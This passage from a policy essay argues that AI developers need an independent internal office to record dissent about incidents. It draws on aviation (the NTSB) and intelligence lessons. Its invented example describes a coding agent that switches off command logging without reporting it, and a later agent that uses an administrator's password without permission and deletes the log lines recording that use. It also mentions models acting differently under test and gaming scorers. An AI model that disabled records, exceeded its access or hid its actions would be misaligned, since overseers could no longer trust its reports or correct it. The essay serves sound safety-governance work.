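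The office may also depend on a sympathetic chief executive for its existence, as the Revision Department depended on AMAN's director. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI has dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and given its duties to other groups. The summary is weak evidence about OpenAI's reasons, and the other groups may do the work well. But a company that can reassign its reviewers while it is investigating an incident can do the same to a dissent office, unless the board appoints the office's head and must approve any change to the office.

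The board also needs to hear dissent early. In July, OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The attack was over by then, and a dissent would have been most useful in June.

### Whether the office should speak or stop things

The existing proposals differ most in how much power they would give reviewers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for a team that would report to the board and give whistleblowers someone to contact, but warns that senior managers could capture it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety claims with deep access to non-public information, and notes that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. *AI threats to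 national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further, proposing that a government agency be able to order AI companies to adopt the security changes it recommends.

| Proposal | What it can see | Whom it answers to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, as Gomez and colleagues describe it | Potentially everything, with tighter limits on sensitive material | The board | Report findings and check repairs |
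| Embedded supervisor, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it | Whatever an employee can see | An independent outside body | Halt a short list of actions |
| Accident board modelled on aviation | Records, the site and the staff | The public and the legislature | Recommend |
| Government incident agency | Everything needed to find the cause | The government | Order changes to security and safety |

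Auditors check whether controls work, and accident boards establish what caused a crash. Either could house a dissent office, but neither's main job is to keep considering an interpretation that the company has rejected.

American aviation shows how much an investigator can achieve without the power to make rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), makes the rules. *Beyond Training* describes this separation as essential because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. Separation would also help a dissent office, because an office that has never approved a model has no approval to defend when the model misbehaves.

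The disadvantage is that people can ignore it. The NTSB had recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the traffic around them. It still wasn't standard when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people (WTOP, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). The board said the technology would have prevented the collision, and blamed the FAA partly for failing to act on recommendations to move helicopters away from the airport (Shepardson, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026).

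The NTSB grades the responses it receives. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that in September 2026 the agency judged that 11 of the FAA's 33 responses after the collision fell short. An AI review office should also grade responses, because this makes a bad response public without giving the office power over the decision. StateScoop describes a Utah proposal that borrows another part of the NTSB model. Companies that test products under state supervision would pledge to publish the findings of incident investigations.

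Public grading would be too slow for agents that can break into another company within days, so there is a case for some power to halt development or deployment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor halt the start of a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set capability level, and permission for agents to operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment in which companies test them. But this list probably would not have covered the most important decision in July, to restart a test after a repair.

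A better power for this office would be to pause whatever activity produced the unexplained incident, and block any restart, for what might be five working days. A named executive could end the hold early by writing to the board with reasons, or extend it if the answer was not ready. NASA's two-week postponement of STS-119 shows how much engineers can sometimes learn in that time. An AI developer is also usually better placed than NASA was with Columbia in orbit, because it can pause a training run and resume it later from a saved copy.

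The office should not have a permanent veto over training or release. Those decisions require weighing benefits against risks, as Michael Griffin did when he overruled two senior objectors and launched STS-121, and they should be made by someone responsible for both. An office with a veto would also share the blame for everything it let through, which would give it a reason to judge later incidents leniently. If society wants someone to be able to forbid a release, a regulator is the better choice.

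Even the power to order a short hold may not work in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They argue that nobody should trust a power to stop things until someone has used or tested it under observation. An AI company could run a drill once or twice a year in which the office stops a real but unimportant job and an outsider times how long the stop takes.

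Congress may settle part of this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, describes a bill called the FRONTIER Act that would combine independent audits, incident reporting and an emergency authority. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has published a blueprint that includes minimum federal standards and independent checks on whether companies meet them. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's own proposal for federal rules depended on assessor institutions that mostly had not been built yet. A company could set up an internal review office before any of these proposals could take effect.

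### An invented incident

Suppose a company is trying out a coding agent on its own software. An engineer asks it to speed up a slow billing program. The agent succeeds, but while working it turns off the logging of its commands and doesn't mention this in its final report. The next morning the engineer notices a forty-minute gap in the log.

The recorder was using a fifth of the machine's processing power, and the agent had instructions to speed things up, so the engineer's team leader thinks the explanation is obvious and marks the incident as a configuration fault. The engineer suspects that the agent switched the recorder off to stop it from recording. She can't prove it, and no law requires anyone to listen to her, so she takes the log to the review office.

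The office classifies the incident as a possible precursor, copies the records and pauses the trial for five working days. A reviewer then asks each side what they would expect to see if they were right.

| Test | If the agent wanted speed | If the agent wanted to avoid being recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder uses almost no processing power | It nearly always leaves the recorder on | It still switches the recorder off fairly often |
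| A program unrelated to recording slows the machine | It switches that program off | It has no special reason to touch it |
| The agent can finish only by breaking a rule | Recording makes no difference | It switches the recorder off around the time it breaks the rule |

Reviewers of AI incidents can repeat much of the incident overnight, which accident investigators can rarely do. The office gives 100 copies of the agent a similar task on a machine where the recorder uses almost no power. Three copies switch the recorder off. Before the test, the team leader had predicted that about one would do so, through clumsiness, and the engineer had predicted about ten.

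Three is roughly ten times as likely on the team leader's prediction as on hers, if the runs are independent. The head of agent research, who has to decide, had given the engineer's reading a 20% chance before the test. She should now give it a little over 2%. She answers on the fifth day, and the office files this record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Official reading | The agent switched the recorder off to save processing power |
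| Dissent | The agent was avoiding being recorded |
| Decision | The trial resumes, with the recorder moved to a machine that agents cannot reach |
| Reasons | The test favors the official reading, and moving the recorder costs little |
| Decided by | The head of agent research, by name, with the date |
| Reopen if | Any agent disables or alters a record when this saves nothing, especially around the time it breaks a rule |

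The engineer has lost the argument but secured an easy precaution. She has also committed to a specific sign that others can recognize even if they don't share her suspicion, much as Major Y. did with the Syrian reactor.

Four months later, a different team is testing a successor model on customer refunds. One agent finds an administrator's password, uses it without permission and deletes the log lines that recorded its use. The team changes the password and prepares to close the incident as a security lapse. A reviewer checks the incident against the register, as the office must do for every new incident, and finds the engineer's entry.

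Suppose everyone agrees that such a deletion is 20 times as likely if the engineer's reading is right as if it is wrong. The chance that it is right then rises from a little over 2% to about one in three. The head of agent research must answer again within five working days. This time she stops all unattended runs of the new model and orders a search for similar deletions in older logs. She might still be overreacting, but the engineer's reading is now likely enough to justify these steps.

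Her first decision was not a bad one. She disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone, which are the four things Rosenbacke and colleagues say a later review should check. Without the register, two teams would have fixed two faults that seemed unrelated. Similarly, in Israel in 2022, some senior officers read Hamas's attack plan without learning that earlier versions existed.

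### Where the analogy fails

The arithmetic in this example is weak because the 2% came from tests on one model and the new evidence came from another. NASA could learn from twenty years of foam strikes because the tanks and orbiters stayed broadly the same. A successor model may have been trained on different data and tasks, and nobody knows exactly how much of what reviewers learned about the old model still applies. A company can reduce this problem by keeping a secure copy of every model involved in a serious incident, so that reviewers can run the same test on the old and new models. It would then have to protect the models with the most serious known problems from theft.

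Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them, a problem engineers did not face when they fired foam at a wing panel. If the agents in the example recognized the overnight trial as a test, some may have left the recorder alone for that reason, and the three-in-100 result would mean much less. The agents that attacked Hugging Face put a good deal of effort into working out how an automated scorer would judge them.

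Intelligence work is a closer parallel than engineering in this respect, because an enemy who knows you are watching can disguise an invasion as an exercise. But Hamas was the same organization in 2022 and 2023, with leaders and declared aims that analysts could study. Reviewers can make tests look like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use, which helps as long as the model cannot tell the difference. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up, leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel praises incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine, but warns that such practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

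The design also assumes that small failures come before large ones. Foam fell off shuttles for more than two decades before it destroyed one, and Hamas rehearsed its attack where Israeli intelligence could follow the drills. An AI system might cause a catastrophe the first time it was able to, or conceal every earlier attempt. The review office would then have no incident to interpret and no dissent to record. Protection would have to come from limits the company had already set on what the system could reach. A register can be empty because a model is safe or because it has not failed yet, so a company should not offer an empty register as evidence that its next model is safe.
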